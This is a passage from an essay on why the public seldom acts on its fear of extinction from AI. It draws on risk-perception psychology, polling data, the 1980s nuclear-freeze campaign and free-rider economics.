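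Neither problem arises in quite this form with extinction from AI. No one can expect to be luckier than her neighbours in an event that kills everybody, and signing a petition doesn't make the signer any safer than people who didn't sign. She may feel better afterwards, but she has no more reason to stop worrying. People can still be too optimistic on everyone's behalf, for example by assuming that competent people are in charge, though the distrust of AI leaders in Quinnipiac's poll suggests that many Americans don't assume this.

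### Being put off by those one cannot help

People can also lose the motivation to help even when their help would work. Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga call this pseudo-inefficacy, the false sense that one's help is ineffective, caused by thinking about people one can't help. In the first study in *Pseudoinefficacy* (2015), they gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each and a letter from a charity. Some students read about one starving child, while others read about two and learned that their donation would go to only one of them. The first group gave an average of 26.5 kronor, and the second gave 20.2.

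The students may have disliked not knowing which child they would help. They also thought a donation was slightly less likely to make a real difference when there were two children, although that result was not quite statistically significant. So this experiment doesn't rule out that they simply doubted the money would help.

Later experiments removed the uncertainty but measured feelings instead of donations. The researchers asked 543 Americans how much "warm glow", the pleasant feeling of having done good, they expected from helping a particular child. The average was 54.9 out of 100 when the child appeared alone, 50.8 beside one child they couldn't help and 47.1 beside six. But when they could help two children, adding a third they couldn't help did not lower the rating in the comparison between separate groups.

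Two more experiments suggest that bad feelings, rather than beliefs about effectiveness, cause the drop. Replacing the six other children with neutral shapes did not reduce the warm glow. Replacing them with unpleasant pictures, such as one of a shark, reduced it about as much as the children had, even though a shark has no bearing on whether a donation will feed a child. If bad feelings are the cause, better evidence that donations work might not prevent the drop.

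Not everyone reacts in this way. In an unpublished manuscript, *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2014), 662 students imagined having $25 to give to one child while seeing six others they couldn't help. The 203 who said the other children put them off would have given $9.45 on average, while the 190 who said seeing those children made them want to help more would have given $14.24. All the students saw the same seven children, and the researchers grouped them by their own answers, so the study doesn't establish that seeing the other six changed what anyone would have given.

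The comparison with AI is loose. In these experiments a donation definitely helps a child, and the mistake is to value that help less because other children go without. A person who campaigns against extinction can't point to anyone she has saved, and she may be right to doubt whether she has achieved anything. But she could make a similar mistake if she dismissed a law that would slightly reduce the risk just because most of the risk would remain.

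In a further experiment with 353 Americans, the researchers told some participants that other donors had already helped the six children. Among the 51 people who were discouraged by the unhelped children, those who heard about the other donors offered much more than those who didn't, and about as much as everyone else. The message contained no new information about the child they were helping.

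## The view that concern comes from media, trust and organised groups

Just hearing what other donors had done made those discouraged people offer more. The fourth explanation, social influence, gives other people a much larger role. On this view, people get most of their worries from others and seldom act unless someone asks them to.

### How an event becomes a signal

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why events that do little physical harm sometimes have enormous consequences. Its main example is the Three Mile Island accident, which devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation and turned more of the public against nuclear power. The accident may also have made people more suspicious of chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

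Kasperson and colleagues borrowed an idea from communications theory, in which a transmitter strengthens some parts of a signal and weakens others before passing it on. When an accident or a scientific finding produces information about a risk, scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends each pick out part of it, interpret it and pass on a new message. The researchers call these people and institutions "amplification stations", though a station can also play a risk down.

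Four features of information about a risk affect public concern: how much information there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is and what associations it carries. Even balanced coverage can raise concern, because reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones.

In the second stage, people and institutions respond, and their responses have further effects. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, then fell by more than 25%.

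How people respond to an event depends partly on what Kasperson and colleagues call its "signal value", or how far it seems to warn of worse to come, which Slovic's students rated for accidents. One example Kasperson and colleagues give is an official who resigns on grounds of conscience, which people may take as a sign that managers are hiding something. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic fits this example well. According to Blaze Media, warnings from current and former employees prompted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for slower development, and his call then became news too.

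The same process can leave people too calm. Kasperson and colleagues give radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious hazards that aroused little public interest. Experts can also filter information before anyone else sees it. In 1984, the US Environmental Protection Agency knew that people were breathing ethylene dibromide, a pesticide also present in leaded petrol. But the public was worried about contaminated food and water, so the agency concentrated on those, and journalists heard little about exposure through the air.

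Some experimental evidence supports the first stage. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a topic and had them pass it along a chain, each person writing a message for the next. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially for dreaded topics. Showing people the original information again did little to correct this.

This view is harder to test against real events. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that social processes did much to shape the events' economic and social effects. It also found that amplification was systematically related to the risks' characteristics, so journalists probably can't turn just any hazard into a national scare.

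The theory lacks a clear baseline for measuring amplification. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts, but in practice researchers compare the public's reaction with expert estimates. Experts disagree so widely about the danger of AI that one researcher could conclude that the news exaggerates it and another that the news plays it down.

### What the news says people die of

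In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared causes of death with coverage in two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Disease killed about a hundred times as many Americans as murder, yet the papers ran about three times as many articles on murder as on disease. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, had found that people consistently overestimated some causes of death and underestimated others that were equally common. Combs and Slovic showed that people tended to give higher estimates for the causes newspapers covered more.

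Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) made a similar comparison for 15 causes of death in 2023, using the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Murder and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year. The three outlets divided their coverage among the causes in very similar ways, despite their different politics.

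Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so one more such death isn't news. But a reader who estimates dangers from the headlines will get them badly wrong. Coverage doesn't closely follow changes in danger either. Our World in Data cites research by Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, which found that changes in death rates explained only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage.

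### Group loyalty and trust

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that communities choose which dangers to fear according to their way of life. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues later developed this into the theory of cultural cognition, according to which people tend to adopt their own group's beliefs about risk. Two people from different groups can therefore read the same article and draw opposite conclusions. A farmer who changes his mind about climate change won't affect the climate, but he may fall out with his neighbours, so he has more to lose by disagreeing with them than by being wrong.

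In a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans, Kahan's team compared the views on climate change of people who valued equality and collective responsibility with those of people who valued hierarchy and individual freedom. The two groups disagreed more when their members were good with science and numbers. If the disagreement came from a lack of information, knowing more science should have narrowed the gap.

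An earlier experiment by the team is closer to the case of AI. In 2009 they asked Americans about nanotechnology, which few knew much about. The cultural groups had similar views without further information, but disagreed sharply after reading a short, balanced account of the benefits and risks. People may therefore agree about a new technology only until they learn enough to connect it with their other loyalties. Loyalty may not be the only reason they disagree, since people with different experiences of business and government can honestly interpret the same evidence differently.

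Trust matters because most people can't inspect a reactor or an AI model but can form an opinion of those in charge of it. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that people who trusted the authorities saw less risk in hazards they knew little about, but that trust made little difference for hazards they knew well. Sjöberg, the critic of the dread model, thinks the overall link between trust and perceived risk is weak. Cause and effect may also run the other way. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon argued in 2005, from British surveys on genetically modified food, that people who already dislike a technology tend to distrust its regulators for that reason.

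Americans have little trust in the people responsible for AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 3% had a lot. The Pulse of NH reports that 49% trust neither party to handle AI, while 26% prefer the Democrats and 19% the Republicans.

Distrust could increase worry and still discourage action. The sociologist William Gamson argued in 1968 that people are most likely to mobilise when they distrust the authorities but believe they can influence them. People who think neither AI companies nor politicians will listen may be angry about AI but see little point in writing to them.

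### Is fear of AI becoming partisan?

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be chance. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change would be about 8 points. The result also seems fairly robust to the question's wording. In 2023 YouGov tried a version that didn't first mention a pause in AI development or fears of profound risks, and the results were almost identical. But liberals are only about a quarter of American adults, so their change alone would raise the national figure by about 5 points.

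Other polls conflict on whether there is a political divide. CBS News reported in September that opinions "don't closely follow age or partisanship", and Travis M. found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern in data from October 2025. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found almost no difference between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and the AP-NORC results in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) show larger gaps.

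| What people answered | When (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | July | 85% | 84% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 13–15 September | 72% (Harris voters) | 61% (Trump voters) | Blaze Media |
| AI's risks are very serious | 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | October | about 75% | about 50% | Los Angeles Times |
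| A high risk of human extinction from AI's growth | 9–13 October | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |

The surveys disagree partly because they asked different questions. When 85% of all respondents agree that AI is at least somewhat risky, Democrats and Republicans can't differ much on that question. They differ more on whether the risk is high or very serious. Timing may also matter, because the two surveys that found the least difference by party or political alignment predate the September warnings. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, the gap was only 9 points, 46% against 37%, on a question about any technology ending the human race.

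Politicians have given their supporters reasons to take sides. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. The Pulse of NH reports that 80% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approve of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Cultural cognition would predict something like this. It would also explain why conservatives' concern did not change during three years of increasingly alarming news, which counts against the idea that more coverage makes everyone more worried.

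AI still divides the parties much less than issues they have long fought over. In the same poll, 54% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 58% opposed a new data centre in their community. The parties seem to be moving apart on how serious the danger is, but majorities of both want the government to do more about it.

### Does one worry push out another?

Kunreuther and Slovic's "finite reservoir of concern" resembles the "finite pool of worry", an idea associated with the psychologist Elke Weber. She suggested that becoming more worried about one danger makes people less worried about others. One piece of evidence was that farmers in Argentina became less concerned about political risks as their concern about the climate increased. Americans' concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008, which also seemed to fit the idea.

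COVID-19 was a much harder test, because a new danger suddenly took over the news and daily life. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Their concern about climate change barely dropped, though it should have fallen noticeably if worry were a fixed quantity. They also considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

Matthew Sisco and colleagues studied worry and attention separately during the pandemic. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change. But people who became more worried about the virus did not become less worried about the climate. If anything, their worry about the climate rose too, perhaps because being frightened of one thing makes the world seem more dangerous.

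Attention therefore seems limited in a way that worry does not, which would explain how many people can be concerned about AI while voters care more about other issues.

### When many people acted: the nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s, many Americans acted on the danger of nuclear war, which could have ended civilisation. Relations with the Soviet Union had collapsed after it invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and some officials in Ronald Reagan's government spoke of surviving a nuclear war. One of them, T. K. Jones, told a reporter that people could survive by digging a hole, covering it with doors and piling earth on top.

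In 1980, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, with each able to verify that the other had stopped. Campaigners began with local votes. Three districts in western Massachusetts backed the freeze in November 1980, and more than 150 town meetings in Vermont did so in March 1982. On 12 June 1982, between 700,000 and a million people marched to a rally in New York's Central Park, in one of the largest protests in American history. That November, voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states where they were on the ballot.

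If the higher estimate is right, about one American in 230 attended the rally. About one Briton in 230,000 attended PauseAI's march in London, a thousandth of that rate. The freeze campaign had some advantages that PauseAI lacks. People had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima, and churches and peace groups already had members to call on. The campaign also gave people who would never travel to New York small things to do close to home, such as raising a hand at a town meeting.

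The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected one that autumn. Reagan won re-election easily in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, and the movement faded. Historians disagree about how much the movement influenced Reagan's later arms agreements with the Soviet Union.

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. William Adams and colleagues interviewed people before and after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their opinions. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that the film made nuclear war more salient to viewers but had only modest effects on their views about policy. These effects are smaller than we would expect if vivid images make people act. Most Americans already expected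 a nuclear war to be horrific, so they may have learned little from the film.

### What set the activists apart

Most people did nothing, even during the freeze campaign. Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw found in 1983 that people in Chicago, on average, put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in two. But Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick reported in 1986 that when Americans were asked an open question about the country's most important problem, usually only a small share named nuclear war.

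In 1987, Susan Fiske reviewed this research in *People's reactions to nuclear war*. She didn't find the inaction surprising, because people do little about most political issues. The issue appeared to be more salient to activists than to other people, and activists appeared to believe more strongly that they could influence politics. Fiske and colleagues had also found that people with concrete images of nuclear war were more likely to be active than people with abstract ideas of destruction.

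Tyler and McGraw found that people who campaigned against nuclear weapons tended to think that citizens could help prevent a war, while people who prepared to survive one tended to think that it was survivable. Both groups took the threat seriously, and each chose the action it thought would work. In *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, Fuld and Nevin (1988) likewise traced inaction to a sense that individual action doesn't matter. They doubted that teaching people about the danger would achieve much unless it also made them feel that their own actions could help.

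Powell describes a 1986 study of American high-school students in which Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman distinguished nuclear concern, or frequent worry about war, from nuclear despair, which involved expecting annihilation. A poll that counts both groups as "worried" would hide this difference, which could matter a good deal for whether people act.

Like the surveys of group efficacy, most of these comparisons can't show what came first, and activism may have increased efficacy and salience.

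Dutch research shows more clearly how people drop out before taking part. Before a huge demonstration against nuclear missiles in The Hague in October 1983, Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed people in a town near Amsterdam. About three-quarters sympathised with the demonstration's aims, and recruitment efforts had reached about 60%. Only 10% intended to go, and 4% went. Most sympathisers dropped out when they had to decide whether to give up a Saturday. Personal ties to the peace movement made people more likely to be reached.

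Alan Schussman and Sarah Soule later found, using an American survey, that being asked was the strongest predictor of whether someone protested. Part of this is selection, because organisers tend to ask people who are likely to say yes. Even so, it suggests that so few people act on their fear of AI partly because few are asked. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article, brought up the killer robots of *The Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A local group that asked him to a meeting might change his mind, but hardly anyone in rural Minnesota is likely to be asked.

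### Do the media lead or follow?

One objection to everything said so far about the news is that journalists may cover what people already fear. Our World in Data accepts much of this, noting that outlets respond to what readers want. It cites a 2024 survey in which 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. The news may have frightened the first group, or frightened people may follow crime news more closely. Some people in the first group may also live in places with more crime.

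In the nuclear case, organisers were campaigning before the most famous broadcast, *The Day After*. It aired three years after the first freeze votes, 17 months after the Central Park rally and six months after the House vote. The film can't have created the movement, and the public's interest in nuclear war may be one reason a network was willing to show it.

Experiments show that news coverage can also cause concern. In the early 1980s, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder showed people edited television news for a week. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence came to rate defence as a more important problem. Because the researchers decided who saw which version, the viewers' earlier concerns can't explain the difference.

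In 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White published a larger experiment, run outside the laboratory. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects, such as immigration or climate, in weeks chosen at random. Over the following week, the extra social media posts on each subject came to about 63% of a normal day's total. This is strong evidence that coverage makes people discuss a subject more, but people can post about a subject without worrying about it.

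The earlier YouGov and Chapman surveys show that people feared AI before the coverage of September 2026, so the coverage didn't create the fear, though it may have strengthened it. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives are about three years apart, so they don't show whether liberals became more worried before or after the coverage increased.

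## The view that doing little is a reasonable choice

A person who fears extinction from AI and does nothing about it may have made a sensible decision. According to the fifth explanation, many people do little for reasons that don't require a bias: they doubt the warnings, think other problems matter more, or can see that nothing they do will change the outcome.

### Why some Americans rejected the warning

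In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. The statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities polled Americans a few days later and found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new online sample of 1,101 adults whether they agreed and why. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed.

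| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The statement's wording partly explains the top answer. Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war ("It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote), but some of them may still want something done about AI. Others brought up climate change, which the statement left out.

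Some reasons for doing little are better than others. One person remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and 39 years later nothing had happened. That is a fair reason to be wary of such predictions. Many people seemed to think that AI's present weakness was enough reason not to act, but that holds only if there will certainly be time to respond later. A few thought AI can only do what people program it to do, although developers train today's systems on huge amounts of data and often can't predict how they will behave.

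People also have reason to distrust the numbers. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project announced that the average person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) traces this claim to a British review of the economics of climate change, which had assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction only for its calculations. The group had presented that assumption as an estimate. It corrected the mistake, but *The Atlantic* had already based an article on it.

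The survey is from 2023, and the researchers didn't weight the sample to match the population. They warn that people may not know their own reasons and may make up plausible ones afterwards. A bigger limitation is that they analysed only the people who disagreed with the statement, because the question is why the majority of Americans, who agreed with it, don't act.

Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise since, but newer polls show that people rank AI low. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people in January 2026 and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more in importance over the past year than any other. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top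 two issues. A quarter of all voters, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, expected it but left AI out of their top two. "Don't care" is too strong, though, because that quarter would include a voter who put AI third, after rent and a parent's medical bills.

The dangers that people bring up themselves are mostly more immediate than a catastrophe. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions, and their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. Theusch, the truck driver who felt he could do nothing to control AI, said in the Los Angeles Times article that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks, which seems a reasonable thing for him to worry about first.

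### Which danger from AI is more urgent

Some experts agree that extinction shouldn't come first. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, responded to the statement on the day it appeared. They argued that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. They expected people using AI maliciously or carelessly to cause any harm a rogue AI might cause, and much sooner. They also distrusted the company heads who had signed, because rules against future rogue systems could entrench those companies' power.

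Lazar and colleagues asked whether the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the company heads should have been shutting down their data centres. If not, and the danger depended on an unforeseeable scientific advance, society could work on reducing the harms AI was already causing. They doubted that people who neglected present harms would handle future ones any better.

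The case for doing little depends largely on how far away the danger is. Since 2023, Hubinger has put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and several company heads have called for a slowdown, so fewer insiders now seem to think there is plenty of time. Even a distant danger can need early work, just as a city may have to start building a flood barrier twenty years before it needs one. Lazar and colleagues accept part of this, since they want institutions that reduce present harms and can also deal with new ones.

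A person with one free evening a month still has to choose how to spend it. Most Americans would probably choose as Lazar and colleagues did. The Decoder reports that Americans surveyed by Anthropic worried far more about people misusing AI than about AI going rogue.

### Leaving it to others

Even someone who thinks extinction from AI is the world's most important problem may have a good reason to do little about it. The American economist Mancur Olson explained that reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

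Suppose 1,000 people live in a valley that floods. Every $100 given towards a flood wall prevents $2,000 of damage, spread evenly among them, so the giver gets back $2. Whatever the others do, each person is $98 better off keeping her $100. But if everyone gave $100, each would be $1,900 better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this kind of situation as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each does better by not cooperating, though all would do better if everyone cooperated.

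Economists call the wall a public good, because it protects people whether or not they paid for it. People who leave others to pay are free-riding. Olson concluded that large groups seldom organise in their common interest unless they can compel members to contribute or offer them something extra, as trade unions did with insurance. Small groups find it easier, because one member's share of the benefit may be worth more than her costs.

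Protection from extinction is about as public as a good can be, since people who don't campaign for it benefit too. They therefore have a reason to leave the work to others. Collective efficacy doesn't remove that reason, because a person who believes that a movement will win may also think it can win without her.

Free-riding is different from despair. Sandman, who advises organisations on how to talk about risk, describes people who "rationally choose not to worry" about a problem they think unsolvable. Like free-riders, they think their own effort would be wasted. News that a campaign is growing should encourage them, but it might make free-riders even less inclined to help.

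Another economist, Anthony Downs, had applied similar reasoning to information in 1957. A voter might need many hours to compare two parties' tax plans, but his vote will almost certainly not decide the election, so he gains very little by getting it right. Economists call his decision not to bother "rational ignorance". Kunreuther and Pauly's homeowner, who didn't look into her flood risk, would have kept the whole benefit of anything she learned. But a citizen who spent six months working out whether Hubinger or LeCun is right would gain almost nothing, because finding out wouldn't change what governments do.

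It may even be rational to ignore the experts. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models a group of people who each add to a shared harm, as polluters do, after hearing a warning they can't verify from an expert who cares only about the welfare of society. If the group is large enough, everyone ignores the warning and acts on what they already believed. This is probably because the polluters know the expert has a motive to exaggerate, since the expert cares more than any one of them does about the harm to others. The model doesn't show that people actually ignore experts for this reason.

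### What one letter is worth

We can put rough numbers on a single act. Suppose a letter to a senator has a 1 in 10 million chance of tipping the decision on a law, and the law would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The letter then raises the writer's own chance of survival by

1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The 1 in 10 million figure is invented, but it isn't absurd. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that in the states where a vote counted most, a voter had about that chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. The average American voter's chance was 1 in 60 million by their estimate.

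American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat over $10 million. At $10 million, raising a person's chance of survival by one in a billion is worth 1 cent. Nobody would spend ten minutes writing a letter in support of a law for that personal benefit alone, but the law would protect everyone else too.

| Whose lives the writer counts | Expected lives saved | Value at $10 million a life |
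|---|---|---|
| Her own | 1 in a billion | 1 cent |
| Her own and four relatives' | 5 in a billion | 5 cents |
| All 340 million Americans' | 0.34 | $3.4 million |
| All 8 billion people's | 8 | $80 million |

Even if she valued a stranger's life at only a millionth of her own, the world's population would matter as much to her as 8,000 of her own lives, and the letter would be worth about $80. So the argument for inaction works well for people who care only about themselves and their families, but poorly for anyone who also cares a little about everyone else.

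That conclusion depends on the law being able to remove a percentage point of risk. The typical American in Coleman and colleagues' surveys could accept this because she put the risk at 5%, though she wanted it to reach 30% before giving it top priority. LeCun could not, since his listed figure is under 0.01%. At that figure, even if the law removed the danger completely, the letter would save fewer than 0.08 lives in expectation. That is still roughly what a few hundred dollars would achieve if given to one of the best malaria charities.

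The law might also backfire. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would get ahead, and Sandman met a similar objection when he campaigned for the nuclear freeze. Many people agreed with him that the arms race could end in mass extinction but were more afraid of Soviet domination. If the letter-writer thinks there is a 60% chance that the law would cut the risk by a percentage point and a 40% chance that it would raise it by the same amount, the number of lives she can expect to save falls from 8 to 1.6. If she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, that number falls to zero and she has no reason to write.

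Some philosophers would reject the calculation, because anyone can make a tiny chance look important by imagining a big enough prize. But rejecting it would also rule out voting for the good of the country, and more than 150 million Americans voted in 2024.

The theory explains well why data centres draw bigger crowds than extinction does. Suppose a new data centre would take $20,000 off the value of a woman's house, and she has a 1 in 500 chance of stopping it by going to a town meeting. Going is worth $40 to her, or 4,000 times as much as the letter. Self-interest therefore predicts full town meetings and small marches, which is roughly what has happened. It doesn't explain why anyone marched in London, or why over a quarter of people signed a petition when Social Change Lab offered them one. They must have cared about others or got something else out of it, such as company or a clear conscience.

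### Why governments neglect rare disasters

Governments have less excuse than individuals for doing little, because they can pass the law themselves. But they can free-ride too. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, pointed out that countries tend to underinvest in preventing disasters because the whole world shares the benefit. Americans are only about 4% of the people whom a worldwide cut in extinction risk would protect, but a cut of one percentage point would still save 3.4 million American lives in expectation. At the same $10 million each, those lives are worth $34 trillion, or roughly what the country produces in a year. So free-riding can't justify the United States in doing little if officials believe the risk is that high, though it might excuse a country as small as Luxembourg.

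*The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) instead argues that people do little about some catastrophes because they are too rare for anyone to learn from. In the tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource each take too much of it, but they can learn from the results. Fishermen who overfish a lake, for example, see their catches shrink and can agree on limits.

He gives three main reasons for neglecting them. One is the "unavailability heuristic", the reverse of the availability heuristic, in which people make too little of a danger when no example comes to mind. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe the same tendency in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*. Another is "mass numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims. The last is "underdeterrence", in which the law does too little to restrain those who create the danger. For example, a company can't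 pay more in damages than it owns, and no court would exist after an extinction to hear a case against it.

Wiener therefore expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, whereas with nuclear power the public worries more. He thinks the impossibility of learning from experience is a better argument for acting early than uncertainty is, but he warns that a careless precaution could create a new catastrophic risk. His account gives only limited support to the view that inaction is reasonable, because two of his three reasons are biases.

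### Dividing money between extinction risks

Those who defend inaction assume that people choose sensibly once they know the odds. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested something close to this assumption with 2,072 Americans. Each participant played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three independent risks of extinction. The instructions gave the chance of each disaster and how far spending would reduce it, and participants had to maximise the chance that none of the three happened.

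Humanity has to survive all three, so the chances multiply:

chance of survival = (*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × (*s*₃ + *a*₃*v*₃)

Here *s* is the chance of surviving a risk if nobody spends anything on it, *a* is how much the whole budget would add to that chance, and *v* is the share of the budget that the risk receives. How much a product grows depends on the proportion by which each number in it grows. Elga and colleagues give the example of two risks that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is then 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

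The best strategy is to spend only on the risk with the lowest ratio of survival chance to *a* until that ratio rises to match the next lowest, and then to divide the remaining money between those two risks.

| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival chance with no spending | 20% | 50% | 60% | 6.0% |
| Points that the whole budget would add | 40 | 40 | 30 | |
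| Best split | $87.5m | $12.5m | $0 | 18.2% |
| Even split | $33.3m | $33.3m | $33.3m | 14.8% |

Participants divided the money too evenly among the three risks. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 when each gets a third. The best splits averaged 0.83, and the participants' splits averaged 1.03. The researchers seem to have used the average split for each problem, which may exaggerate the evenness. If half the participants gave everything to A and half gave everything to B, the average would be an even split between A and B, which nobody chose.

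People noticed where money would help but paid much less attention to the existing chance of survival. When the researchers fitted a simple formula to the best splits, the weights were 2.98 on how much money would help and 3.63 on the existing chance of survival. For the participants' own splits in the first experiment, the weights were 2.39 and 0.97.

Difficult arithmetic might explain this, so a second experiment made the sums easier. One group read about chances of survival instead of chances of disaster. Another was also told by how much the whole budget would multiply each chance, which is almost all the information needed to find the best split. Neither group did any better. In the second group, 59% failed a comprehension question, and even those who passed it divided the money badly.

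These results count against the claim that people choose well even when they know the probabilities. Elga and colleagues gave participants the odds and the goal, and participants could not leave the work to anyone else, so neither different values nor free-riding can explain the mistakes. But the participants were laypeople who were paid a flat $3 to allocate imaginary money. They also divided a fixed budget, so the experiments don't show whether people spend too little on extinction risks overall.

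The mistake also does less harm when the risks are small. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance by one percentage point is worth only 10% more than raising the second by the same amount, so ignoring the difference matters little. If the first chance were 50%, as in Irving's coin toss, raising it would be worth almost twice as much.

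## Whether sudden mass deaths worry people more than deaths spread over time

Elga and colleagues' participants compared extinction risks with one another. Governments more often have to compare a possible disaster with deaths that happen a few at a time. Two ideas from psychology imply opposite answers about which should worry people more. If people dread a hazard partly because it can kill many at once, a hundred deaths in one afternoon should worry them more than a hundred over ten years. Psychic numbing, the finding that feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, suggests that the deaths spread over ten years should worry them more.

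Suppose the distress that an accident causes depends on the number of deaths in this way:

distress = deaths^*b*

If *b* is 0.5, an accident that kills 100 people causes 10 units of distress. A hundred accidents that each kill one person cause 1 unit apiece, or 100 in total. If *b* is more than 1, the large accident causes more distress than the hundred small ones, and if it is exactly 1, only the total number of deaths matters. This assumes that people react to each small accident separately. Someone who reads that 100 people died on the roads last year sees a single number, so numbing would reduce their distress as much as it would for a disaster that killed 100.

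It can be sensible either to avoid or to prefer a risk that everyone dies together. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) notes that the American president and vice-president don't travel together, so that one crash can't kill both. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family should travel together. Suppose a family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes has an unknown defect that will make it crash. Each person has a one in four chance of dying whether they fly together or separately. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that they all live, and if they die, none of them will be left to grieve.

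People may also have a reason to fear sudden losses that is unrelated to grief. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* compares 100 deaths at once with 10 a year for ten years. Its simulations suggest that the sudden loss does more damage to a population over time, because when the deaths are spread out, the people who die in later years have had longer to have children.

### Flying and driving after September 2001

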